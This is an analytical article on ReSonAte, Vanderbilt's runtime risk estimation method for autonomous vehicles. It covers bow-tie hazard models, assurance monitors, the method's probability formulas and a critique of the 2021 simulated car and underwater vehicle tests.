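# ReSonAte, Vanderbilt's runtime risk assessment framework for autonomous systems

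## Safety arguments before ReSonAte, 2018 to 2020

ReSonAte (Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems) is a method for estimating how likely an autonomous vehicle is to have an accident and revising that estimate while the vehicle operates. Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues at Vanderbilt University introduced it in *ReSonAte* (2021). The method starts from a hazard diagram that engineers draw at design time, and lets the probabilities in that diagram vary with the weather, faults and the output of onboard monitors.

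ReSonAte is a method for cyber-physical systems, which are machines, such as cars or underwater vehicles, in which software senses and controls a physical process. Their builders often have to argue in writing, with evidence for each step, that the machine is safe enough for a stated environment. This written argument is called an assurance case, or a safety case if it covers only safety. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins note in *Safety Cases* that new British systems in defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before approval.

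Safety cases used to be long prose reports, in which gaps were easy to miss. *A Methodology for Automating Assurance Case Generation* (Ramakrishna, Hartsell and colleagues, 2020) cites the Clapham rail crash and the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster as cases of substandard, unsystematic safety documentation. Tim Kelly of the University of York devised a remedy, Goal Structuring Notation, which lays out the argument as a tree. The top node holds the main claim (such as "the vehicle avoids collisions"), the branches split it into smaller claims, and each leaf points to evidence. Assumptions have their own nodes.

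A safety argument can fail when those assumptions no longer hold. Ramakrishna and colleagues tabulated their test results for each part of a remote-controlled model car called DeepNNCar. The camera worked best under even lighting of 800 to 1,000 lumens. The lidar, a laser range finder with a reach of 12 metres, was reliable in smaller indoor rooms. An argument for the car's automatic brake that cites those tests is good in a small, evenly lit room. If the car is driven outside at dusk, the argument tree stays the same, but the test evidence no longer applies. A sensor failure can also make the evidence inapplicable, even if the car stays in the room.

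Learning-enabled components, whose behaviour comes from training data, make failures harder to foresee because a training set is finite and nobody can list everything it leaves out. In *Model-Based Design for CPS with Learning-Enabled Components*, Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues (2019) warned that a neural network may produce a wrong answer in an unfamiliar situation without anything alerting the rest of the system. They added that developers of such systems rely almost entirely on test results, which are generally not enough for a safety-critical machine.

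### DARPA's Assured Autonomy program

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, announced a program on this problem on 16 August 2017. In the announcement, program manager Sandeep Neema argued that existing safety standards assume a human in the loop and a system that stops learning once it is in service (DARPA, 2017). Testing alone was impractical. In *Assured Autonomy*, Neema (2017) cited a RAND Corporation estimate that testing driverless cars would take 11 billion miles, 500 years and $6 billion.

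The program's stated goal was "continual assurance". As DARPA's *Assured Autonomy* defines it, engineers give assurance only provisionally at design time, then monitor, update and re-evaluate it in operation as the system and its surroundings change. DARPA divided the work into four technical areas:

- design for assurance, meaning tools to verify and test learned components;
- assurance monitoring and control, to catch trouble in operation;
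- dynamic assurance, to represent assurance cases formally and evaluate them online;
- integration and experimentation platforms, the vehicles on which the other teams would try their tools.

Neema also gave bidders illustrative targets for the three phases, which were to last 18, 15 and 15 months. A dynamic assurance case was to handle 10 pieces of conditional evidence (evidence that counts only while some condition holds) in the first phase, 100 in the second and 1,000 in the third. Monitoring overhead was to fall from 50% to 10%. None of these targets measured whether a risk estimate made during operation was correct.

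ReSonAte came out of the underwater part of the program, where the defence contractor Northrop Grumman worked with teams from Vanderbilt and the University of Pennsylvania. In the first phase, they had to assure an autonomous undersea vehicle as it inspected seafloor infrastructure, following a set path with no prior map of the area. According to DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020), the learned component significantly cut the time and energy needed for the test mission and did in one mission what would typically take several. DARPA published no figures with these claims, most of which concern efficiency. Neema said that important work remained before real-world deployment, including better coverage of hazard scenarios.

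### The ALC project and its toolchain

Vanderbilt's share of the program was the Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC) project. Gabor Karsai was principal investigator, with Xenofon Koutsoukos, Taylor Johnson, Janos Sztipanovits and Abhishek Dubey as co-investigators. Vanderbilt University's *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems (ALC)* gives the funding as $7.4 million and the dates as April 2018 to April 2022. The project aimed to turn assurance argumentation into "a dynamic, operational concept", according to its vision statement, which Karsai later quoted in *Assessing Robustness and Resilience of AI*.

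Most of what the team had built by 2020 served the design stage. The ALC toolchain is a web-based environment for designing, training and testing systems with learned components and for arguing their safety. In a 2019 paper, Hartsell and colleagues use it on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. The engineers first draw the vehicle as connected blocks, such as sensors, fins, thruster and controller. The path planner block has two interchangeable versions. The first is a conventional algorithm that reads the pipeline's true position from the simulator, which no real vehicle could do. The second is a neural network that has only camera images. To produce training data for the network, the conventional planner steers the vehicle through many pipe layouts, once without disturbances and once with random ones, so that the data include moments when the vehicle is off course.

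All the runs took place over a flat seabed in clear water, and the pipe kept the same size and colour throughout. An assurance case has to state such limits, and real conditions at sea will not always stay within them.

For every run, the toolchain stores the models, settings, data and trained networks together, so that an engineer can trace a network back to the images it was trained on and repeat the training. In 2020 the team added automated workflows. *Workflow Automation for Cyber Physical System Development Processes* (Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2020) describes how developers had until then carried results from one step to the next by hand, changed the settings and kept checking whether a run had finished. A workflow model chains these jobs and can repeat them until the network is good enough.

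The same environment also held the assurance cases. The full case for the underwater vehicle had about 100 blocks in Goal Structuring Notation, and its top goal was that the vehicle would never hit the pipeline. An engineer could click from a piece of evidence to the test data behind it or to the component it concerned. These links helped reviewers, but people still had to write the argument.

Work on automating the writing of assurance cases had barely begun. Engineers elsewhere often start from an assurance case pattern, a template drawn from earlier successful cases, and fill in the details of their own system. Even that is tedious and error-prone, according to *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models* (2024). In 2020, Ramakrishna and colleagues proposed a generator that breaks claims down step by step instead of using templates. A person writes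 the top claim, for example that a following car always keeps a minimum distance from the car ahead. The tool searches a table of evidence for direct support. If it finds none, it uses the design diagrams to split the claim and searches again, reusing evidence from similar branches. People still had to collect the evidence and judge whether it was sufficient, and the generator's integration into the ALC toolchain was planned but not yet done. Hartsell, Mahadevan and colleagues published a further paper on the subject, *Automated Method for Assurance Case Construction from System Design Models*, in 2021, the same year ReSonAte appeared.

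### Assurance monitors

One part of the toolchain, the assurance monitor, did monitor the vehicle in operation. It reports when a learned component receives inputs unlike its training data. *Assurance Monitoring of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Boursinos and Koutsoukos, 2020) presents one for classifiers, such as a network that recognises traffic signs.

They set aside some of the training data as a calibration set and give each example in it a strangeness score. One simple score counts how many of an example's nearest neighbours in the training data carry a different label. When a new image *x* arrives, the monitor tries every possible label *j* and computes

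*p_j(x)* = (number of calibration examples at least as strange as *x* with label *j*) / (number of calibration examples).

The monitor keeps each label whose *p* is above a threshold ε. With 1,000 calibration examples and ε = 0.05, it keeps a label if more than 50 of the examples are at least as strange as the new image would be with that label. If one label remains, the monitor accepts the prediction. If several remain, it raises an alarm. If none remain, the image may be unlike the training data.

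The mathematics guarantees an error rate of at most ε if new inputs come from the same distribution as the old ones. That condition fails when the surroundings change, so in unfamiliar surroundings the useful output is the alarm. In *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Cai and Koutsoukos built monitors for that case and tested them on a simulated emergency brake. The slides of Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe the test. A car approaches an obstacle at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away. Its vision network was trained only on light rain, 0 to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. One version of the monitor compresses each image and rebuilds it. A poor reconstruction marks the image as unfamiliar, and a run of unfamiliar images sets off the alarm. The monitor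 detected heavier rain in under a second, with very few false alarms. At these speeds, the car covers 25 to 28 metres in a second, about a quarter of the distance to the obstacle.

### The missing number

An alarm of this kind measures how unusual the input is, but does not give the probability of a crash. A strange image may be harmless on an empty road but dangerous behind a stopped lorry, though much less so if the car also has a working radar brake. The assurance case did not give this probability either. The 2020 generator's confidence score rated the credibility of the written argument, not the current danger of driving.

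The group still lacked a general way to estimate an accident rate from a hazard analysis and current conditions. Its closest work was a monitor for the model car, described in a 2019 Vanderbilt paper. The monitor used past data and the car's current state to estimate the probability that the car would stay within its safe working region, but it covered only one small robot and one kind of failure.

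Others had tried to make safety arguments respond to events. John Rushby proposed runtime certification in 2008, and Denney, Pai and Habli set out dynamic safety cases, using an aviation example, in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (2015). Hartsell and colleagues summarise such proposals as adding monitors to the assurance case and using their readings to update the reasoning during operation. As an early step, the 2015 paper offered principles and a lifecycle, and identified what a formal version would need.

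*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) describes the traditional view that a safety argument was invalid to begin with if it needs changing after the system enters service. This is a reasonable objection to updating the argument of a conventional brake. But engineers use learned components because they cannot foresee every situation in advance, which the traditional view would require them to do.

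A separate line of work calculated risk directly. Engineers describe the system as a set of discrete states and assign a risk to each action that moves it from one state to another, and the machine takes the least risky action. Researchers showed that runtime risk estimation could work in avionics and medical devices. But the number of states grows exponentially with the number of conditions, a problem called state-space explosion. Twenty yes-or-no conditions make more than a million combinations, and each extra condition doubles the count. Hartsell and colleagues judged that this growth may limit such techniques to fairly simple systems, since a vehicle's control software often has deadlines of tens of milliseconds.

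### The ordinary bow-tie diagram

ReSonAte uses a much simpler model, the bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers already used to picture hazards. In a diagram for a pan of oil heating on a stove, the left side shows the threats, which are events that can start a path towards an accident, such as the cook answering the phone and forgetting the pan, or the thermostat sticking. The knot in the middle is the top event, when the oil catches fire. At that point control is lost, but nobody has been hurt yet. The right side shows the consequence, a burning kitchen.

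Barriers sit on the paths from the threats to the top event and from the top event to the consequences. A kitchen timer may stop the forgotten pan from causing a fire, and an automatic cut-off may do the same for the stuck thermostat, so both are prevention barriers. A lid that smothers the flames is a recovery barrier because it acts after the top event. With several threats on the left and several consequences on the right, the diagram looks like a bow tie.

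The diagram works well as a picture but has two weaknesses as a way to calculate risk. It is static, so it doesn't change when the timer's battery is flat. It also needs figures for how often cooks forget pans and how often a lid puts the fire out. Data on both are scarce, so the figures mostly come from specialists' judgement.

Researchers had worked on both weaknesses well before 2021. Some used Bayesian methods to learn the bow-tie diagram from data and update its probabilities, some used fuzzy sets to turn vague expert opinion into numbers, and others ran simulations to generate missing data. Hartsell and colleagues accept that these methods made the bow-tie usable for calculation, but object that the hazard information still dates from the design stage, which is too early for a machine whose surroundings keep changing. In the kitchen example, these methods would improve the estimate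 for an average timer but would not provide one for the timer with a flat battery.

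## How ReSonAte calculates risk

ReSonAte keeps the bow-tie diagram and replaces its fixed figures with functions of current conditions, such as whether the kitchen timer's battery is flat.

### The state and the extended diagram

Hartsell and colleagues write the current state as *s* = (*F*, *e*, *m*). *F* is the set of faults present, such as a failed radar, *e* lists environmental conditions, such as the amount of rain, and *m* lists the outputs of the onboard monitors, including the assurance monitor. The values in *e* and *m* can be yes-or-no or continuous.

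ReSonAte's design includes a diagnosis program for cases where a monitor's alarm doesn't identify the fault behind it. The program works out which faults would explain a pattern of alarms. The simulated car didn't need one because its detectors identified each camera fault directly.

Engineers decide how much detail goes into the state. More conditions can make the model more realistic, but each one adds probabilities to estimate. A barrier only needs to depend on the few conditions that affect it most.

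The extended diagram attaches two functions to the bow-tie:

- *f_e(t, s)* is the expected number of times threat *t* occurs per minute in state *s*;
- *f_b(b, s)* is the probability that barrier *b* succeeds in state *s*.

Threat frequency can depend on location as well as weather. In *Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues (2022) used ReSonAte on a similar simulated car and gave threats a higher frequency at intersections than on side roads.

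The 2021 car has one diagram, for collisions with obstacles in the road. Its two threats are a pedestrian crossing the road and another vehicle in the car's path. The neural network that drives the car is the prevention barrier against both. The top event occurs when the car approaches an obstacle at an unsafe speed. The recovery barrier is a radar-based emergency brake that overrides the network, and the consequence is a collision.

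Hartsell and colleagues give these success probabilities for the emergency brake:

| Condition | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| Rain up to 20% of the simulator's maximum | 0.833 |
| Rain above 20% and up to 40% | 0.700 |
| Rain above 40% and up to 60% | 0.714 |
| Rain above 60% and up to 80% | 0.042 |
| Rain above 80% | 0.056 |
| Radar failed, in any weather | 0 |

Rain adds noise to the simulated radar, so the brake performs worse in heavier rain. The two slight rises in the table are probably sampling noise.

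ReSonAte requires each diagram to have exactly one top event, with at least one threat before it and at least one consequence after it. No other events may come between them, and paths may join or split only at the top event. If a hazard has a longer chain of events, engineers divide the chain into several diagrams, and the consequence in one becomes a threat in the next.

Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, use bow-tie diagrams that are less restrictive than ReSonAte's to model an aircraft that taxis by itself. Their diagrams can include any number of intermediate events, and each barrier can have its own diagram because a barrier is itself a system whose parts can fail.

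Even a chain of bow-tie diagrams treats causation as linear, with one event leading to the next. Suppose a pedestrian steps out just as a van stops in the next lane. The car could swerve around either one alone, but not both. ReSonAte adds the risks from the two threats as if each arrived separately. Hartsell and colleagues acknowledge that bow-ties cannot express complex interactions between events, but say linear models are sufficient for many common hazards. That is reasonable for a car approaching a single obstacle, but less convincing for dense traffic, where the timing of several events matters.

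### From threats to a hazard rate

When the state is known, the calculation takes two steps:

top-event rate = sum over all threats of [*f_e(t, s)* × the failure probabilities of that threat's prevention barriers]

*λ* = top-event rate × the failure probabilities of the recovery barriers

A barrier fails with probability 1 − *f_b(b, s)*. The resulting hazard rate, *λ*, is the expected number of consequences per unit of time, given the current state.

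To illustrate with invented figures, suppose each of the car's two threats occurs once a minute, and the network fails to handle each threat with probability 0.6. The top-event rate is then 1 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.6 = 1.2 per minute. If the emergency brake fails with probability 0.3, the hazard rate is 1.2 × 0.3 = 0.36 collisions per minute.

The hazard rate can exceed 1, so it has to be converted to a probability. If collisions occur independently and the rate *λ* stays constant, the chance of at least one collision in time *t* is 1 − e^(−*λt*). In this example, the chance in one minute is 1 − e^(−0.36), or about 30%. If the radar fails while road conditions stay the same, the brake's success probability drops to 0 and the hazard rate rises to 1.2, which raises the chance of a collision within a minute to about 70%.

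ReSonAte looks up or calculates a few probabilities for the current state and multiplies them, so it doesn't need to store a risk for every combination of conditions. This avoids the state-space explosion that limited earlier methods.

Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently of each other once the state is known, which is a weaker condition than full independence. For example, heavy rain may impair both the network and the emergency brake, but the calculation allows for that if both success functions account for rain. The result can be wrong if the state leaves out a shared cause of failure.

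Hartsell and colleagues point out that the emergency brake uses radar and does not depend on the camera images. Separate sensors are a good reason to expect fewer shared failures. But the commands from both barriers pass through the same motion software and brake controller. A fault in either could defeat both barriers at once, and the car's diagram includes no such fault.

*Assessing Cyber Risks in Hydropower Systems Through HAZOP and Bow-Tie Analysis* (Frempong-Kore, Sahay and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the spillway gates of a hydropower plant. Barriers that looked independent on the bow-tie diagram could share network infrastructure, so a single attacker could disable several of them.

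Risk factors can also coincide without an attacker. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) give rain as an example in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, which describes the safety method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams. Rain shortens the distance at which sensors detect an obstacle and makes the road slippery. Late detection therefore tends to coincide with long stopping distances, and a model that treats the two as independent may underestimate the risk. In ReSonAte's tests, the simulator varied both rainfall and the water lying on the road, but the emergency brake's success function includes only rainfall and radar failure.

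BMW's method represents such links in a Bayesian network, a graph of which variables directly influence which others. This can capture shared causes that ReSonAte's multiplication misses, but it requires more modelling, as well as joint data on the variables that depend on each other.

### When the state is uncertain

Hartsell and colleagues assume that the vehicle knows its environmental conditions exactly. This is easy in a simulator, where rainfall is a setting, but a real car would have to measure it, and a small error could change the calculated risk considerably. In the brake's table, the success probability is 0.714 at 60% of maximum rain but 0.042 just above 60%. With the 1.2 top events per minute from the example, the hazard rate jumps from 0.34 to 1.15 collisions per minute.

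Assuming that the state is known is partly a convenience, since ReSonAte also has equations for an uncertain state. Engineers list the possible states and give each a probability *P(s)*, with the probabilities adding up to 1. Before the vehicle enters service, they base these probabilities on the expected distributions of conditions such as weather and faults. Once it is operating, observations narrow down which states are likely.

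The correct way to handle uncertainty about the state is to calculate the hazard rate in each state, weight it by the probability of that state, and add the results. The paper gives this general rule, but its Equation 3, for the rate of consequences, instead averages the top-event rate over all states, separately averages the failure probability of the recovery barriers, and multiplies the two averages.

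This understates the risk if the same condition weakens both prevention and recovery. Take two equally likely states, again with invented figures. In heavy rain there is 1.0 top event per minute and recovery fails with probability 0.9. In dry weather the figures are 0.2 and 0.2. Averaging the complete hazard rates gives

0.5 × (1.0 × 0.9) + 0.5 × (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.47 collisions per minute.

Averaging separately, as in Equation 3, gives

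(0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.2) × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33.

The second answer is about 30% too low because it combines the many top events that happen in the rain with a recovery barrier that works well only in the dry. If the condition weakened one side and strengthened the other, Equation 3 would overstate the risk instead.

The error disappears when the state is known, because there is only one state to average over. Hartsell and colleagues' equations for the car take this simpler form. The error therefore matters most for estimates made at design time and for a vehicle in operation that cannot determine which state it is in.

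### Learning the probabilities from simulation

Most of the probabilities have to come from data. To measure a barrier, the engineers run simulations in which only one threat can occur, while the weather and faults vary. Every top event must then have come from that threat, so

probability of success = 1 − (top-event rate ÷ threat rate).

For the car, the threat occurred exactly once in each run, so it was enough to count the runs that ended in a top event. The same procedure works for recovery barriers, with the top event in place of the threat and the consequence in place of the top event.

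To produce the runs, an engineer uses a scenario description language, a small formal language, to list the parts of a scene and the range of values each may take. A program then samples scenes from that description. For the car, the town and route stayed fixed, while cloud, rainfall and water on the road each took a random value from 0 to 100. More powerful languages existed, but they were made for cars. Hartsell and colleagues wrote a simpler one that could also describe scenes for an underwater vehicle. They used plain random sampling, which was adequate because their prototypes failed often, but it would rarely capture the failures of a more reliable system.

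For a yes-or-no condition, such as whether a camera is blurred, they estimate the success probability with Laplace's rule of succession:

*P(b | condition)* = 1 − (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Here *n* is the number of runs in which the condition held, and *k* is the number of those runs in which the barrier failed. If a barrier never fails in 10 runs, the rule gives 1 − 1/12, or about 0.92, instead of 1. Werling and colleagues use the same rule for sensor failures and explain that it comes from treating every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before any tests.

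The rule gives good barriers a lower success probability than their observed success rate, and bad barriers a higher one. The emergency brake's two lowest probabilities for rain, 0.042 and 0.056, match 1/24 and 1/18, the values the rule gives if the brake failed in all of 22 runs and all of 16 runs. If the figures did arise that way, the brake had no successes in heavy rain, and the nonzero probabilities come entirely from the rule.

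Counting does not work as well for the assurance monitor, whose output is a continuous number. There, the team fits a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, choosing the one that makes the simulation results most probable. Ramakrishna and colleagues print the curve for their version of the car. With monitor output *m*, its contribution to the network's success probability is

1 − 1 / (1 + e^(−0.049(*m* − 5.754))).

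This value is 0.57 when the monitor's output is 0 and falls to 0.33 at an output of 20, the threshold for classing images as unfamiliar. ReSonAte can therefore raise its risk estimate gradually before the monitor sounds an alarm.

The network's success depends on seven variables: the assurance monitor's output, and a blur detector and an occlusion detector on each of three cameras. (An occlusion detector reports that something is blocking the view.) The six detectors alone have 64 possible combinations of outputs, and measuring each combination properly would take a great many runs. The team instead estimates the effect of each variable separately and combines the results:

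*P(b | s₁, …, sₙ)* = [*P(b | s₁)* × … × *P(b | sₙ)*] / *P(b)*^(*n* − 1)

*P(b)* is the barrier's overall success probability. Without the divisor, the formula would count that probability once for every variable. The 2021 paper numbers the variables from 0 to *m*, which makes *m* + 1 of them, but gives the exponent as *m* − 1 instead of *m*, apparently a slip in the notation. In the 2022 formula, Ramakrishna and colleagues start with the sigmoid and multiply by *P(b | s)*/0.4 for each of six detectors. This divides by 0.4 six times, which is correct for seven variables.

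Each detector scales the success probability up or down. In the 2021 figures, the network's success probability is 0.270 when the right camera is blurred and 0.443 when it is not. Dividing these by 0.4 gives factors of about 0.68 and 1.11.

The formula resembles a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that treats each clue as separate evidence. The formula requires the variables to be independent when the barrier succeeds. In all their examples, Hartsell and colleagues also assume that the variables are independent overall, which removes a further correction term. They defend this treatment on the grounds that it scales to more variables and needs less data.

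The assumptions simplify the calculation, but they are doubtful for this car. The assurance monitor receives the same camera images as the blur detectors, so if blur makes an image look unfamiliar, the formula may count the same problem twice. The formula also cannot represent conditions that do more harm together than their separate effects imply. A car may cope with one blurred camera because it has two others, but be nearly blind when all three are blurred. In that case, the three blur factors multiply to about 0.56, so the formula still gives the network more than half its average success rate. When the assumptions fail badly, the formula can return a probability above 1. With an overall success rate of 0.5 and two favourable conditions that each raise it to 0.8, it gives 0.8 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.28.

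Werling and colleagues use made-up sensor data to show that such combinations are easy to miss. A set of 100 trials that changed one factor at a time missed the effect of the other vehicle's orientation, which depended partly on speed. A set of 96 trials that covered every combination of high and low values for four factors detected it. They also note that a few factors and simple interactions usually account for most of a system's behaviour. Engineers could therefore test the most likely combinations, such as several blurred cameras, and keep separate estimates for everything else.

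Sigdel's *Tools for Assured Autonomy* describes a plugin that automates part of this work for the underwater vehicle by connecting ReSonAte to the ALC toolchain. The plugin extracts top events and collisions from recordings of simulated encounters with moving obstacles and passes them to ReSonAte for analysis.

### Checking the assurance case during operation

An assurance case usually contains an argument that the residual risk, the risk that remains with safeguards in place, is tolerable. Engineers traditionally calculate that risk once, at design time. In *Safety Assurance Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, Hartsell (2021) proposes using the running estimate of the hazard rate to re-evaluate the argument periodically as conditions change while the vehicle is moving.

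Every event in the diagram has a severity class, and every class has a maximum acceptable rate. For the car, a threat has no severity in itself, the top event is minor, and a collision is catastrophic. If an event's estimated rate rises above the limit for its class, ReSonAte can mark the corresponding goal in the assurance case as invalid without changing the rest of the argument.

Denney and Pai also let residual risk change after a system enters service, but over its whole lifetime. In their taxiing example, the target is at most one aircraft leaving the side of the runway per million taxi operations, and they revise the risk assessment using operational records. They are wary of systems that trade safety against performance from one situation to the next. Operators may relax a safeguard, see no accident and relax another, while the real risk slowly rises. ReSonAte could have this problem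 if operators relaxed a safeguard because the estimated risk was low.

Hartsell and colleagues let the vehicle switch to a contingency plan when the risk exceeds the threshold. A car stops, and an underwater vehicle surfaces. These actions carry their own risks, since a car that stops in a traffic lane may be hit from behind. The diagram for obstacles ahead does not cover that collision, so the engineers would need another diagram to judge whether stopping is safer than driving on.

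## The 2021 tests on a simulated car and underwater vehicle

Hartsell and colleagues tested ReSonAte in simulation on a car and a small underwater vehicle. Only the car test, which ran in the open-source driving simulator CARLA, compared many risk estimates with the outcomes that followed.

### The car and its weak points

The car is the one in the bow-tie example, driven by a neural network with a radar-based emergency brake as backup. The team ran 300 simulations to estimate the probabilities for one barrier, which is fewer than five for each of the 64 combinations of camera-detector outputs. For the network, these are the probabilities of handling a threat:

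| Camera fault | With the fault | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Centre camera blurred | 0.351 | 0.417 |
| Left camera blurred | 0.378 | 0.409 |
| Right camera blurred | 0.270 | 0.443 |
| Centre camera blocked | 0.342 | 0.421 |
| Left camera blocked | 0.395 | 0.404 |
| Right camera blocked | 0.395 | 0.404 |

The network drives poorly even without these faults, handling only about four threats in ten. Blocking a side camera makes almost no difference. Blurring the right camera seems much worse than blurring the left, but that may be chance. With an overall success rate of 0.4, the figures imply that the right camera was blurred in about 75 of the 300 runs. That is enough to estimate a probability near 0.3 only to within about ten percentage points either way.

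As long as the radar works, rain accounts for much of the variation in this car's risk. It matters far more than any single camera fault because of its effect on the emergency brake. If the network fails with its average probability of 0.6, a threat ends in a collision about 10% of the time in light rain and 57% of the time when rain exceeds 60% of the simulator's maximum. By comparison, the worst camera fault raises the network's failure probability from 0.56 to 0.73.

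### Comparing the estimates with the outcomes

About 600 validation runs produced 608 data points. Collisions averaged 0.829 per minute, or one every 72 seconds. At that rate, the chance of at least one collision in a minute is about 56%.

The estimates were easy to test because the car crashed so often. If it had crashed once in 100,000 minutes, 600 one-minute runs would almost certainly have contained no collisions, and the team could not have checked the estimates. The same problem would arise with a car fit for public roads.

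Hartsell and colleagues scored the estimates by their log likelihood. The likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the recorded outcomes, given the estimated collision rate. This product is tiny, so statisticians use its logarithm, which is negative for these data. A value closer to zero means a better fit.

ReSonAte's changing estimate scored −709.8. A fixed rate of 0.829 collisions per minute scored −740.7.

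The paper mistakenly describes the gap as a likelihood ratio of 30.9, which is the difference between two logarithms. The ratio itself is e^30.9, or roughly 26 trillion. If the data points are independent, such a ratio is very hard to attribute to chance.

But the improvement on each data point was small. A factor of e^30.9 spread over 608 points means that ReSonAte typically made the recorded outcome about 5% more probable than the fixed rate did. The overall ratio is enormous because these small gains multiply. A small gain per point doesn't necessarily mean the method is bad, since chance decides much of what happens in a single run. If the risk of a crash is 50%, even a perfect estimate of it can't be used to predict which runs will end in one.

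The fixed rate was fairly hard to beat for a constant because the team took it from the outcomes themselves, which engineers choosing a constant before the runs could not have done. In an alternative abstract on the project's website, Hartsell and colleagues say their approach "outperforms static risk estimates produced from the assurance cases". That is therefore plausible for a car like this one, but their published comparison used the constant from the outcomes, not a figure from an assurance case.

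Outperforming a constant collision rate is weak evidence for a method meant to respond to changing conditions. A stronger baseline would use two collision rates, one for rain up to 60% and one for heavier rain. Because the brake deteriorates sharply at that point, this baseline might match much of ReSonAte's advantage without a bow-tie diagram or camera monitors. The team didn't test such a baseline or run a competing runtime method on the same drives, although they cite earlier work that assessed risk from road information using dynamic Bayesian networks, which track probabilities over time. The results therefore don't show how much of the improvement came from ReSonAte's way of combining evidence.

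### Errors at the high end

Hartsell and colleagues also report a strong correlation between their estimates and actual collisions. Higher estimates tended to go with more collisions, which is useful for ranking situations by danger. But the correlation does not show that the estimated rates were right, because it would stay the same if every estimate were doubled.

ReSonAte overestimated the risk when its estimate was above one collision per minute. One possible cause is that the formula can count the same camera problem twice, which would raise the estimate most when several monitors report problems.

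The error hardly affects a decision to stop the car, because any sensible limit on risk would be far below one collision per minute. It matters more when every option is dangerous. A car choosing between driving on in heavy rain and stopping in a traffic lane has to compare the two risks, and overestimating the risk of driving on could make it stop when driving on is safer.

In a separate comparison, the team ran six scenes 20 times each. With repeated runs, one can compare a scene's estimated crash probability with how often the car crashed. Twenty runs are enough to expose a large error in the estimate but not a moderate one, because if the true chance of a crash were 50%, the car would usually crash between 6 and 14 times.

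It is also unclear from the paper how much the validation scenes overlapped with those used to estimate the probabilities. The calibration runs varied the weather but used only one route in one town. If the validation runs used that route too, they tested whether the estimates hold under new combinations of weather and faults on the same road. A different road could change how often pedestrians appear, how early the cameras can see them and how much room the car has to brake, so good results on the first route would be weak evidence that the estimates hold on another.

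### Computing cost

The risk calculation took 0.3 milliseconds on average, which is negligible even for software with deadlines of tens of milliseconds.

The monitors added much more time. With them running, each cycle of the car's software took 0.217 seconds instead of 0.024. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 3 metres in the longer time, compared with 30 centimetres in the shorter one. Measured by cycle time, the overhead was about 800%, far above DARPA's illustrative targets.

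Not all of this should be attributed to ReSonAte, since a car with learned driving software needs monitors of some kind anyway. Engineers could also run them on a separate processor, or run them less often than the driving software, because rain and camera faults usually change more slowly than steering commands. But the 0.3 milliseconds cover only the final calculation, which is of little use without the monitor readings that come before it.

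### The underwater vehicle

The second test was closer to Vanderbilt's work with Northrop Grumman in DARPA's program. It used a simulated BlueROV2, a small underwater vehicle with six thrusters that a person normally steers through a cable. In the simulation, software steered it along a pipeline.

In the bow-tie diagram, the threat was an obstacle within 30 metres, the top event was an obstacle within 5 metres, and the consequence was a collision. Hartsell and colleagues took the probabilities from 350 simulations.

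In one plotted run, a thruster lost power after 45 seconds. The estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the control software redistributed the work among the thrusters.

A runtime risk estimate should rise after a fault, fall after a repair, and update while the vehicle is still moving, as this one did. But a single run cannot show whether 0.25 was the right number. To check it, the team would have needed to do many runs with the same fault and see whether about a quarter ended in a collision.

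Daniel Stojcsics, one of ReSonAte's authors, led a separate study of thruster faults on the simulated BlueROV2, *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (2021), with Boursinos and other colleagues. They trained a neural network to find faults from the commands sent to the thrusters, their actual speeds and the requested change of heading. If a horizontal thruster is down to 63% efficiency, for example, the network should place it in the 60% to 70% band. The control software then reduces the other thruster in the pair to 65% so that the vehicle stops pulling to one side. If efficiency falls below 50%, the software switches off both thrusters, which halves the horizontal thrust. The vehicle can hold its course again but is slower, so it makes sense that the collision risk would fall after the adjustment but not disappear.

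Stojcsics and colleagues tested this on 60 short missions, each with one faulty thruster. Without the repair, the vehicle failed to finish 27 of them. With it, their tables point to six failures, all with a rear thruster down to 41% efficiency. (The text of the paper assigns those six to the vehicle without fault detection, which contradicts both its tables and the figure of 27.)

They also report that the vehicle's average distance from its planned path fell from 5.75 metres to 1.63. The first average includes every failure, but the second leaves out the two kinds of fault that the vehicle still could not handle. Averaged over all 20 kinds of fault, the distance fell from 5.75 metres to about 2.0. This is still a large improvement, and it supports the direction of the change in ReSonAte's plotted run. It cannot confirm the values of 0.25 and 0.15, because the study measured path-following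 and mission completion, not how often the vehicle hit something.

The study also shows how a runtime risk estimate could go wrong. On its own, the fault-finding network was right about 84% of the time. An assurance monitor and a decision rule raised this to about 94% by rejecting the roughly one in eight outputs that looked unreliable. When the software rejects an output, it carries on as if the thrusters were healthy. A risk calculation that relied on the same decision would then leave any fault out of the state and underestimate the risk. Delay is another problem, since the repair took 2.4 seconds on average and more than 8 seconds for one mild rear-thruster fault.

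The ALC toolchain's documentation includes a similar scenario, *Challenge Problem 2*, that other users can try. A thruster drops to 79% efficiency after 50 seconds while the vehicle follows a pipe, and the software detects the fault within one to five seconds.

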